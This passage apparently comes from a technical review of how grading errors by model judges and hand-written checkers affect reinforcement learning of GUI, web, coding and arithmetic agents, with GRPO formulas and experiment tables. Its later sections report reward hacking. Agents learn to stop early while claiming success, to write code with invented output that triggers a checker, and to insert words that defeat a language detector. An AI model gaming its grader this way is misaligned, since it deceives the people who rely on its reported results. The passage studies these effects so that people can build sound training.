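Extra reasoning helps weak judges more than strong ones. It raised the accuracy of the small Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.8 points but that of Claude Opus 4.6 by only 0.4. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting. Majority voting also adds little, because the judges tend to misjudge the same runs.

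Stronger judges cost more. At list prices, judging all 1,019 runs once cost $86 with Claude Opus 4.8 (about 8.4 cents per run), $45 with GPT-5.5 (about 4.5 cents) and $2 with Gemini 3 Flash (about 0.2 cents). Sun and colleagues consider a modest training run of 200 updates, with 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks per update. Its 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5. At the same rates, Gemini 3 Flash would cost about $100.

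On the full set, the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash is only 2.7 points less accurate than Claude Opus 4.8, but it accepts 20.2% of failures, compared with 11.1% for Opus. On the hard set, it accepts 55.6%, compared with 30.3%. Several thousand dollars per run may be acceptable to a large company, but a university group that needs many runs could not easily afford it. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a cheap judge of their own.

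### Strict judges and the direction of error

Model judges err mostly by accepting bad work, unlike the checkers in the previous section, which erred mostly by rejecting good work. Lù and colleagues measured both on the same web runs. The most precise of their twelve judges, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, while the checkers had a precision of 83.8%.

In the earlier example of 100 runs with 25 successes, GPT-4o would reject 4 successes and accept 9 failures. With 13 errors, it would be about as accurate as the checkers, which made 14, but most of the checkers' errors were rejected successes.

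The judge's leniency also varied between agents. On WebArena, it put GPT-4o's success rate at 50.0%, compared with the experts' 42.3%, and Qwen2.5-VL's at 52.6%, compared with their 33.3%. It therefore ranked the two agents in the wrong order, as the checkers had, even though it overestimated success and the checkers underestimated it.

A change of prompt can be enough to make a model judge strict. The Youtu-Agent Team gave GLM-4.5V two prompts. The first asked only whether the run had succeeded, and the second also asked for redundant steps, the first error and a better action. Accuracy was similar, at 82.0% with the first and 80.1% with the second, but the second prompt raised the share of successes rejected from 7% to 23% and lowered the share of failures accepted from 29% to 16%. Asking a judge to look for faults evidently makes it count minor ones against a successful run.

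A judge's errors also depend on the underlying model. When Xue and colleagues applied WebJudge to the runs collected by Lù and colleagues, its precision was 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini, the latter close to that of the checkers. But o4-mini rejected many successful runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on WebArena was 33.3% by o4-mini's judgments and 55.1% by the experts'.

A model's behaviour as a judge in one set-up may not carry over to another. In OSReward, Qwen3.5-27B was lenient, rejecting 3% of successes and accepting 30% of failures. *StructAgent* (2026) used the same model with a WebJudge-style procedure on web tasks and compared its verdicts with human labels on 150 runs. It rejected 14 successes and accepted 7 failures. Both the tasks and the procedure differed, so it is unclear which caused the change.

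Training on narrow data can make a judge far too strict. SE-WSM-7B, trained on 860 runs of 43 tasks in the Chrome browser, rejected 80% of the successful runs in *CUARewardBench* and accepted only 9% of the failed ones. Its accuracy was 54.8%, little better than chance.

To describe a judge properly takes two numbers. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of models that grade written answers, treats a judge as giving the correct verdict with probability P_c and otherwise guessing. When it guesses, it accepts the answer with probability P₊. If a is the share of failures accepted and r the share of successes rejected, then

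a = (1 − P_c) · P₊
r = (1 − P_c) · (1 − P₊)

and therefore

P_c = 1 − a − r
P₊ = a / (a + r)

The first quantity is also called Youden's index, J. It equals the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted, so it is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The second gives the direction of error, with values above 0.5 for lenient judges and below 0.5 for strict ones. Among the judges of written answers, P₊ ranged from 0.99 for Llama 2 70B to 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B, so both lenient and strict judges also occur outside GUI runs.

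In OSReward, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 have almost the same J (0.66 and 0.65) but very different P₊ (0.91 and 0.22). Claude Opus 4.8 is more informative than both, with a J of 0.80, and better balanced, with a P₊ of 0.56.

Accuracy merges the two kinds of error in proportions that depend on how often the agent succeeds. If p is the share of runs that succeed,

accuracy = p · (1 − r) + (1 − p) · (1 − a)

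On OSReward, GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite differ by less than a percentage point in accuracy. If each judge's error rates on successful and failed runs stayed the same elsewhere, GPT-5.2 would be 90% accurate and Doubao 75% with an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. With an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, GPT-5.2 would be 77% accurate and Doubao 93%. Which judge is more accurate could therefore change as the agent improves during training.

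Precision also depends on the agent's success rate. If an agent succeeded in 100 of 1,000 attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 would accept about 91 of the successes and 100 of the 900 failures. More than half of the attempts it rewarded would be failures, even though its accuracy would be 89%.

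## What random grading errors do to the policy gradient

An agent can improve even if most of the runs that earn a reward are failures. The policy gradient depends on differences in reward between runs, so the agent learns as long as its successes are rewarded more often than its failures. Random errors shrink the gap between these two rates. How much this affects the gradient depends on the grader's two error rates and the agent's success rate.

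### From error rates to advantages

Suppose again that a grader accepts a share a of failed runs and rejects a share r of successful ones, and that nothing else about a run affects the verdict. With s = 1 for a true success and s = 0 for a failure, the expected reward is

E[reward | s] = a + (1 − a − r) · s = a + J · s

The average reward is *a* for a failure and *a* + *J*, which equals 1 − *r*, for a success. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors in language model training, starts from the same formula.

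If a share p of the agent's runs succeed, the average reward is q = a + J · p, and GRPO uses this average as its baseline. Subtracting it leaves

success: (a + J) − q = J · (1 − p)
failure: a − q = −J · p

The constant a has cancelled, and the two values differ by J. GRPO then divides both by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a reward that is 1 with probability q and otherwise 0, this is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The expected advantage of a success therefore exceeds that of a failure by

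gap = J / σ

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for very large groups. In groups of eight, the mean and standard deviation vary around these values.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that dividing by σ cancels the main effect of random errors. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same factor, does leave GRPO's advantages unchanged, and random errors change the expected reward in this way. But they change the actual rewards of only some runs, which adds variance, so σ does not shrink in proportion to J.

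### Two judges and an agent that succeeds 10% of the time

If an agent succeeds on 10% of its runs and the grader is perfect, σ is 0.3 and the gap is 1/0.3 = 3.33. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge in OSReward, accepted 91.1% of successes and 11.1% of failures, so J is 0.80. It would accept 19.1% of this agent's runs, so σ would be 0.393 and the gap 0.80/0.393 = 2.04. The table gives the same calculation for other judges.

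| Grader | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | J | Rewarded runs that are real successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 0.80 | 48% | 2.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 7.8% | 0.65 | 51% | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 0.66 | 26% | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 0.46 | 17% | 0.94 |

Five of every six runs that Qwen3-VL-30B rewards are failures, yet it still gives successes a higher expected advantage than failures. But on OSReward's hard set, it accepted 98.8% of successes and 98.5% of failures. The difference between these rates, J, is 0.003, which leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from. Claude Opus 4.8's J falls to about 0.40 on the same set.

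These rates come from a fixed sample of 1,019 runs, and an agent in training produces different runs. If the agent stops making obvious mistakes first, its remaining failures may look more like the hard set. Gupta and Joshi cite a model verifier that caught a smaller share of wrong answers as the model writing them got stronger, falling from 68% to 17%. That verifier was tested outside GUI work and outside training.

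*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) proves that random errors multiply GRPO's expected gradient by J · σ₀/σ, where σ₀ is the standard deviation under a perfect grader. In the example, this factor is 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.28 for Qwen3-VL-30B. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, the factor is J.

Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so a smaller gradient need not mean smaller steps, as Hou points out. But the update still becomes less reliable, because GRPO's advantages always have the same overall spread, and random grading errors reduce the share of it that reflects real success. As a rough estimate, averaging out the noise equally well takes 1/0.61² ≈ 2.7 times as many runs with Claude Opus 4.8 as with a perfect grader, and about 13 times as many with Qwen3-VL-30B.

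### Learning, drift and decline

Rad and colleagues turn the gap into an equation for the course of training. Let u be the share of runs on a task that fail, so u = 1 − p, and let η be the learning rate. In the simplest version, a single number, the log-odds of failure, controls whether the agent fails. The average update lowers this number by η · u(1 − u) · J/σ. The factor u(1 − u) appears because the algorithm needs both successes and failures to compare. Converting the change in log-odds into a change in u brings in the same factor again, which gives

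du/dt = −η · (J/σ) · u² · (1 − u)²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, the share of failed runs falls towards zero.
- If J is 0, the expected change is zero, and the success rate only drifts with the randomness of sampling.
- If J is below 0, the share of failed runs rises until the agent always fails.

A grader with a good overall J can have a negative J on individual tasks. The checker that stored the name of a former chief executive rejects every right answer and accepts the outdated one. Its J on that task is therefore minus the share of failed runs that give the outdated name, or −1 if all of them do. If the agent never succeeds at a task, u equals 1 and the right-hand side of the equation is zero, however good the grader is.

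When J is positive, the equation predicts that grading errors delay learning. In a numerical solution, raising the success rate from 10% to 50% takes about 1.4 times as long with Claude Opus 4.8's error rates as with a perfect grader, and about 2.6 times as long with Qwen3-VL-30B's. These figures assume constant error rates and leave out the extra noise in each update. Rad and colleagues summarize the prediction as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors change how fast the agent learns but not where it ends up.

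They tested this on coding, where they could add errors to reliable verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests served as the true grader, and they flipped its verdicts at chosen rates. Each setting had eight attempts per problem, 1,410 updates and five repetitions. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems.

| J | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Solved after training | Change in points |
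|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The results change direction close to J = 0, as predicted. The model collapsed surprisingly fast at J = −0.1, given how slowly it improved at J = +0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero, and that this would further lower the effective J. The experiment supports the predicted direction and the slower learning, but 1,410 updates are too few to show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

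Some models have improved a great deal when J was zero. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Some researchers attribute Qwen's gain to GRPO's limits on each update, which may amplify habits the model already had. Others think Qwen's training data included benchmark questions. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a grader is informative, especially with Qwen models.

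### False positives cost more while the agent is weak

At a J of 0.3, the coding model gained 3.2 points when all the errors were false negatives (rejected successes) and 1.8 when they were all false positives (accepted failures). The formula for the gap explains the difference. When most runs fail, even a modest false positive rate produces many undeserved rewards, which raises q towards one half and increases σ, so the gap shrinks. False negatives make rewards rarer, which reduces σ, so GRPO gives more weight to the rewards that remain. At the model's initial success rate of 12.8%, the gap is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives.

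Rad and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the end of training. In their equation, the share of failures eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if the grader never rejects a success, and only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. But this would make false negatives more harmful than false positives, and they observed the opposite. The explanation also depends on the model almost always succeeding, and theirs still failed about 80% of the time.

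The order reverses for strong agents. If a grader makes only one kind of error, false positives do more harm when the agent's success rate is below 50%, and false negatives do more harm when it is above 50%. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which have almost the same J, show a similar pattern. At a success rate of 10%, the gap is larger with the stricter GPT-5.2 (1.86, versus 1.36 with GPT-4o). At 90%, it is larger with GPT-4o (2.2, versus 1.4 with GPT-5.2).

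J alone can therefore be a poor guide for choosing between a checker and a judge. In the earlier example of 100 web runs, the checkers accepted 56% of successes and about 4% of failures, for a J of 0.52. GPT-4o accepted 83% of successes and 12% of failures, for a J of 0.71. Yet for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the gap is about 1.8 with either grader.

### When a whole group gets the same verdict

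A group produces no update when all its verdicts are the same. With a perfect grader and a success rate of 10%, this happens in 43% of groups of eight, because all eight attempts fail. Claude Opus 4.8, as the grader, would wrongly accept at least one attempt in 61% of these groups, so about a quarter of all groups would produce an update despite containing no success. If the errors are random, the grader is equally likely to accept any of the eight failures, so these updates add noise but cancel out on average.

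Grading errors do the most damage on very hard tasks. In one of Hou's settings, a one-billion-parameter model solved 0.08% of maths problems, so all eight attempts failed in 99.4% of groups. Only about 40 groups in a run of 6,400 would have contained a success to learn from. If the grader had accepted 1% of wrong answers and rejected no right ones, its J would have been 0.99, but 7.7% of groups would have contained a false success and only 0.6% a real one. Hou avoided the problem by adding three worked examples to the prompt, which raised the success rate to 18.3% and gave about 80% of groups mixed verdicts.

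Lenient judges can also remove the signal by accepting every run in a group. At its error rates on the hard set, Qwen3-VL-30B would accept all eight runs in almost 90% of groups, including most of those that contained a real success.

Errors can affect a whole group at once, too. If a new version of an application breaks a checker's parser, every attempt at the task may fail. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, analyse a simple case in which one random draw decides whether the grader rejects all the successes in a group, and another whether it accepts all the failures. If each happens 10% of the time, then

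- 81% of groups keep their correct advantages,
- 18% get eight identical verdicts and have no effect,
- 1% have every advantage reversed.

The average is the correct advantage multiplied by 0.8, which is again J. Errors shared by a group do less damage than the same number of errors in individual runs, because they cannot create reward differences in a group where every attempt had the same outcome. This holds if the errors are drawn anew each time, but a parser that stays broken removes its task from training.

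### One verdict for hundreds of actions

Rad and colleagues treat each complete output as a single choice, so their equation predicts how often runs succeed but not which actions the agent learns. This limit matters for GUI agents because GRPO gives every action in a run the same advantage. A batch of 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks, with 250 steps per run, contains 64,000 actions but only 256 verdicts. If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, about 6,400 actions get an advantage based on a wrong verdict. Longer runs do not average out the errors, because all the actions in a run share the same error.

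PPO can limit the damage from a grading error to part of the run. Its value model learns to predict the grader's average verdict, which is a + J · v when the true chance of success is v. In the first section's example, choosing landscape raised the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, and the agent then saved to the wrong folder. With Claude Opus 4.8's error rates, a well-trained value model would raise its prediction from 0.35 to 0.75. The landscape step would therefore get an advantage of +0.40, compared with +0.50 under a perfect grader. The bad save would get −0.75 if the grader correctly rejected the run and +0.25 if it wrongly accepted it.

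In this example, the mistaken verdict changes only the credit for the last action. With the λ ByteDance chose for UI-TARS-2, it would also change the credit for earlier actions, but mostly those in the last twentieth of the run. This protection depends on accurate predictions from the value model, which has to learn them from the same noisy verdicts.

### Why experiments disagree about tolerance

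The following experiments tested random grading errors in mathematics and coding, and none used GUI agents. Their results range from no measurable loss to a loss of half the final score.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and inverted all the rewards in randomly chosen groups. They scored the model by the average share of unit tests it passed, which was 0.890 without noise. The score stayed within one point of that when they inverted up to 20% of groups, was about two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the data at 20% are compatible with a loss of almost three points. When they instead inverted the rewards of individual runs, a rate of 10% lowered the score by about two points, though they repeated that setting only once.

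Hou also flipped individual verdicts while training a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. With 10% flipped, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from correct rewards. With 30% flipped, the figures were 61% and 83%, measured at an earlier point and on different problems. Flipped verdicts did more harm when Hou used the grader to pick the best of 32 answers. There, a 10% error rate removed 43% of the possible gain, because a single false positive can lead to a wrong pick, while training averages over many verdicts.

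Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B tolerated inverted rewards on 40% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. At that rate, J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found equally large differences between models when they flipped rewards individually. The table compares final scores, and the two rows for Plesner and colleagues have the same error rate.

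| Experiment | Model | Errors | J | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, coding | Qwen3 8B | Whole groups | 0.8 | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Plesner and colleagues, coding | Qwen3 8B | Single runs | 0.8 | 88.4% | 86.3% |
| Lv and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | Whole groups | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B | Single runs | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |
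| El Mansouri and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-4B | Single runs | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |

Whether errors affect groups or single runs explains part of the disagreement. It cannot explain why the last two rows differ, since they have the same noise, task and training method. Some property of the models that the theory omits must also matter.

### How a delay becomes a lasting loss

The prediction that noisy training catches up assumes unlimited time. Suppose instead that training stops after the number of updates that would raise the success rate from 10% to 50% with a perfect grader. By the same equation, an agent trained with Claude Opus 4.8's error rates would reach about 31%, and one trained with Qwen3-VL-30B's would reach about 16%. Additional updates are expensive for GUI agents because each one requires running hundreds of virtual machines or browsers and paying for more verdicts.

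If the trainer uses a KL penalty, even unlimited training time may not make up for random grading errors. This common penalty grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. It equals a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Training settles where the penalty's pull towards the starting model balances the push from the rewards. Random errors weaken only the push, so the policy settles closer to the starting model.

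El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, the final success rate is strictly lower with random errors than without, however long training lasts. In their model, each round of training leads to a new success rate

p_new = 1 / (1 + (1 − p₀)/p₀ · exp(−J / (β · σ)))

where p₀ is the starting model's success rate and σ depends on the current one. With p₀ = 10% and a strong penalty of β = 1, repeated rounds settle at 45% for a perfect grader, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8's error rates and 23% for Qwen3-VL-30B's. A weaker penalty would allow all three to rise further.

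The analysis by Rad and colleagues leads to a similar balance point, and they switched the penalty off in their coding experiment to avoid it. When J is negative, the penalty helps by stopping the decline before the agent fails every time, but it cannot make a misleading grader useful.

El Mansouri and colleagues trained with a KL penalty, for a fixed number of passes through the data, and without GRPO's usual limits on each update. Gupta and Joshi suggest that this set-up may account for part of the large losses in that study. Restoring the limits in a short test raised the score under noise by about six points.

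### Errors that depend on the run

All these formulas assume that the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the run succeeded. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors random and all others systematic. When they added random false positives or false negatives to an arithmetic task, at rates of 20% and 50%, training mostly took longer and ended at a similar level. Under systematic errors, neither the average error rates nor J predicted the outcome.

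Judges of GUI runs do not satisfy this assumption. If they did, a judge's J would be the same on any set of runs chosen without looking at its verdicts. But J is much lower on OSReward's hard set, which consists mainly of runs that the human labellers disagreed on.

Judges also tend to repeat their errors. If a judge were wrong 10% of the time by chance, judging the same runs again would change 18% of its verdicts, but Sun and colleagues observed changes of only 6–9%. Different judges also share many errors. If three judges were each 90% accurate and erred independently, their majority vote would be right 97% of the time. In OSReward, a vote among the three best judges was only about a point better than the best one alone. One likely cause is that the agent's own account of the run influences all of them.

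Hand-written checkers violate the assumption too, because they reject particular wordings and routes. For rule-based checkers in mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between errors on eight attempts at the same problem, although problem difficulty may explain part of it.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang replaced correct reference answers in mathematics problems with wrong answers that a model had produced, rather than flipping verdicts at random. Training on these data gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on clean data. The model earned a 149% higher average reward on the noisy data, because the wrong answers matched mistakes it already tended to make.

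Real judges have also made models worse when the formula would predict improvement. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62, well within the range where random errors would only slow learning. With systematic errors, the result depends on which runs the judge gets wrong and whether the agent can learn to produce more of them.

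## Grading errors the agent learns to exploit

An agent in training can make a grader's mistakes more common. Suppose a model judge tends to accept runs that end with a confident statement that the task is complete, even when the agent stopped early. Each time the judge accepts a failed run that ends this way, the policy gradient makes that ending more likely. The next batch contains more of these runs, so the judge accepts a larger share of failures. An exploitable error is a false positive like this one, tied to behavior the agent can learn.

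GRPO's advantage formula shows when a trait spreads. Let x be the share of runs on a task that have the trait. If the grader accepts a share q₁ of the runs with the trait and q₀ of the runs without it, a run with the trait has an average advantage of

(1 − x) · (q₁ − q₀) / σ

where σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. The trait spreads whenever q₁ is larger than q₀. True success affects the result only through the grader's verdicts.

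### From a 1% error rate to collapse

Suppose an agent can either attempt a task, which succeeds 20% of the time, or stop early and claim success, which never completes the task. The judge grades every real attempt correctly but accepts 90% of the early stops. At first the agent stops early in only 1% of runs, so the judge accepts 1.1% of all failures and its J is 0.99.

An early stop nevertheless has an average advantage of +1.71. A real attempt averages −0.02, because four out of five fail. This difference stays between 1.4 and 1.9 in the table below. For simplicity, we assume that each round of training doubles the odds of stopping early and that the agent gets no better at the work.

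| Rounds | Early stops | Average reward | True success | Failures accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.21 | 20% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.37 | 15% | 26% | 0.74 |
| 7 | 56% | 0.59 | 9% | 56% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.84 | 2% | 84% | 0.16 |

The average reward quadruples while true success falls almost to zero. J stays above zero throughout, so the equation for random errors, which assumes fixed error rates, would predict steady improvement.

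If real attempts succeeded more than 90% of the time, stopping early would earn less reward than doing the task, and the agent would unlearn the habit. The outcome therefore depends on whether the agent's skill improves faster than its use of the shortcut increases. If the agent still does the work and just adds the confident claim, the judge accepts nearly every run. Most groups then contain only identical verdicts, and learning stalls at whatever level the agent has reached.

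### An untrained judge on live websites

Yang and colleagues compared judges while training their four-billion-parameter web agent. Each judge received the screenshots, the agent's account, and the browser's feedback on every action. A run without a final answer earned no reward, so every rewarded run included the agent's statement of the result. The researchers instructed the judge in its prompt to trust the screenshots if they contradicted the text.

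One of their examples shows why that instruction matters. A user asked for the closest five-star dentist to a zip code. The agent searched a directory, applied the rating filter and confidently named a dentist 0.2 miles away. The screenshots show that the directory was searching around Quincy instead of the zip code, and the judge rejected the run. A judge that relied on the final answer would have rewarded the agent for ignoring the location.

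Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B without further training, and an eight-billion-parameter judge they had trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts and explanations for 12,500 runs. Training with the unmodified Qwen judge produced higher rewards than training with either of the others, but substantially lower success on Online-Mind2Web. Yang and colleagues call this clear reward hacking, meaning that the agent earned reward without doing the intended task. With the judge trained on GPT-4.1's output, reward and success both rose steadily and stayed close to the levels seen with GPT-4.1.

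The final scores were also similar on average. Over three benchmarks, the agent trained with GPT-4.1 averaged 68.4% and the one trained with the distilled judge averaged 68.3%, up from 52.0% before reinforcement learning. On two of the benchmarks, however, their scores differed by about five points, with each agent ahead on one.

On 500 held-out runs from different stages of training, the distilled judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of verdicts, with an F1 score of 92.1. These figures measure how closely it copies GPT-4.1, including any mistakes. Against the human labels collected by Lù and colleagues, its precision was 72.8% and its recall 72.5%. Yang and colleagues consider these results a lower bound, because the human-labeled runs lack the browser feedback that the judge normally reads.

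GPT-4.1 also scored the success curves, so any errors it shares with the distilled judge would not show up in them. GPT-4o and o4-mini produced the final benchmark scores, which makes the similar averages more convincing. GPT-4.1 was separate from the untrained Qwen judge and apparently a stronger grader.

However, an agent can earn high rewards and still have low success without exploiting the judge. A lenient judge with purely random errors would also give higher rewards and slow the agent's learning. With the same judge, Yang and colleagues used each batch of runs for three passes of updates instead of two, and rewards stayed high while success peaked early and then declined. They attribute this to overusing old data. Grading the same runs in two ways and tracking the difference over time would give stronger evidence of exploitation.

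### Two verdicts on every training run

Wan and colleagues made this measurement on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. They trained agents based on Qwen3-VL-8B for 75 steps. The reward came from a model judge, either their own SeekJudge or one of two earlier systems, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. OSWorld's checkers graded the same runs without influencing training. The table gives changes and gaps in percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of task.

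| Source of reward | Rise in runs it accepted | Rise in runs the checkers accepted | Unconfirmed rise | Gap at start | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld checkers | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

A positive gap means that the judge accepted more runs than the checkers did. CUAJudge's acceptance rate started below the checkers' and ended almost 18 points above it, so its initial strictness did not predict its later leniency. Only about a sixth of the improvement CUAJudge measured also appeared in the checkers' results.

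OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but its agent also improved the least as measured by the checkers. A stable gap can mean the agent found little to exploit, but it doesn't show that the agent learned much from the reward.

Some of the unconfirmed rise may be good work that the checkers wrongly rejected. An agent that learned valid solutions the checkers don't list would widen the gap without exploiting anything. This could affect the figures for all three judges, but it seems unlikely to add 25 points for one and only 3 or 4 for the others on the same tasks.

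Gupta and Joshi describe a similar drift in a medical experiment where a judge marked answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that a weak judge newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. In both the medical and the GUI case, error rates measured before training would have understated how often the worst judge was wrong later.

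### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Experiments with real judges cannot isolate one error, because each judge makes many kinds. Egashira and colleagues therefore took a task with exact answers, sums of three to six decimal numbers, and added chosen errors to a perfect checker. They trained two models with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps. Afterwards the models answered the following shares of new questions correctly:

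| Wrong answers the checker accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those naming a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the rewarded word was a polite one, the models learned to open with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. Progress stalled once nearly every answer contained the word and so earned the reward. When the rewarded word was the name of a programming language, the models learned to write code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic, and their performance collapsed.

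A checker's error rate can change quickly during training. By about step 50, the checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer, because the models had learned to give answers close to the right one. Egashira and colleagues then accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the accepted range and lowered the initial error rate. But the results got worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the one-sided range led the models to systematically over- or underestimate.

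To predict a trigger's effect, they define its conditional advantage as the average advantage a perfect grader would give to outputs containing it. This is positive if the trigger tends to accompany correct answers and negative if it tends to accompany wrong ones. They tested about 60 three-word phrases, each present in 5–15% of outputs before training, with one training run per phrase.

Two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but different frequencies. The first, taken from the prompt's instructions, appeared in 12.8% of outputs. The model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering, and its true average reward fell to 0.02. The second, which introduced a check of the result, appeared in 5.9% of outputs, and true reward reached 0.89, about the same as with a perfect checker. The model could earn the same reward by answering correctly without the second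 phrase, so training gave it little incentive to use that phrase more.

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even when they were rare at first. They spread along with correct answers until the checker accepted almost everything.

A trigger also has to work reliably for the agent to exploit it. When naming the programming language earned a reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model first got worse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. This fits the earlier example, in which the agent has less reason to use a shortcut once doing the task properly earns more reward.

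Systematic false negatives did less harm, since a model can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo kept using English but inserted repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. A web agent whose checker accepts only a bare name would probably make a milder adjustment and stop answering in full sentences.

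Occasionally using a perfect checker helped, but in most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. Using the checker for one step in ten was enough to keep progress from plateauing, though progress was still delayed. Preventing the collapse required using it for one step in two.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Real graders also contain persistent errors that agents do not learn to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined unit tests for short Python problems, where weak tests accept the same wrong program every time. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before running the comparison.

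Two groups of models, all starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, were trained on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five runs per group. One group's rewards came from the original tests, about three per problem. The other's came from a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Both groups were scored on new problems using the larger test set.

The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more training reward, but the models trained with them were only 0.20 points worse on new problems (one-sided 95% confidence bound: below 0.75 points). False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. Their share also showed no growth when training continued to 800 steps.

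The extra reward was partly due to mistakes in the larger test set. Zhang classified all 2,821 programs that the original tests rewarded and the larger set rejected, and confirmed that 48% were wrong. The original tests had still rewarded more than a thousand wrong programs, but this did not make wrong programs more common.

Zhang attributes this to the selection of errors the model already made before training. On most of the persistent problems, the untrained models produced the same wrong outputs, and the weak tests accepted them. A correct program in the same group received the same reward as a wrong one that passed, so the advantage did not favour the wrong one. All the accepted programs were false positives in only 12% of the groups that had any.

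The wrong programs also had little in common, and all 55 confirmed on the problem with the most persistent errors were different. A wrong program that passes three weak tests for one problem usually doesn't help with the next, while an ending that a model judge accepts may work on hundreds of tasks.

This difference suggests that many faults in hand-written GUI checkers are harder to exploit than a judge's tendency to accept the agent's account. A checker that looks at only two paragraphs of a document rewards one kind of mistake on one task. But Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find a pattern that passes many weak tests. In an unplanned analysis, Zhang found that performance on problems with weak original tests improved 1.6 points less when those tests supplied the reward. The effect did not replicate clearly in two other model families.

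### What decides whether an error spreads

An agent cannot exploit a grading error if it never produces the behaviour that triggers the error. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the programming-language experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never mentioned the language during training, and the error had no effect. An agent is more likely to produce the triggering behaviour if its training is larger or more varied, or if it learns to imitate another model's runs and some of them contain that behaviour.

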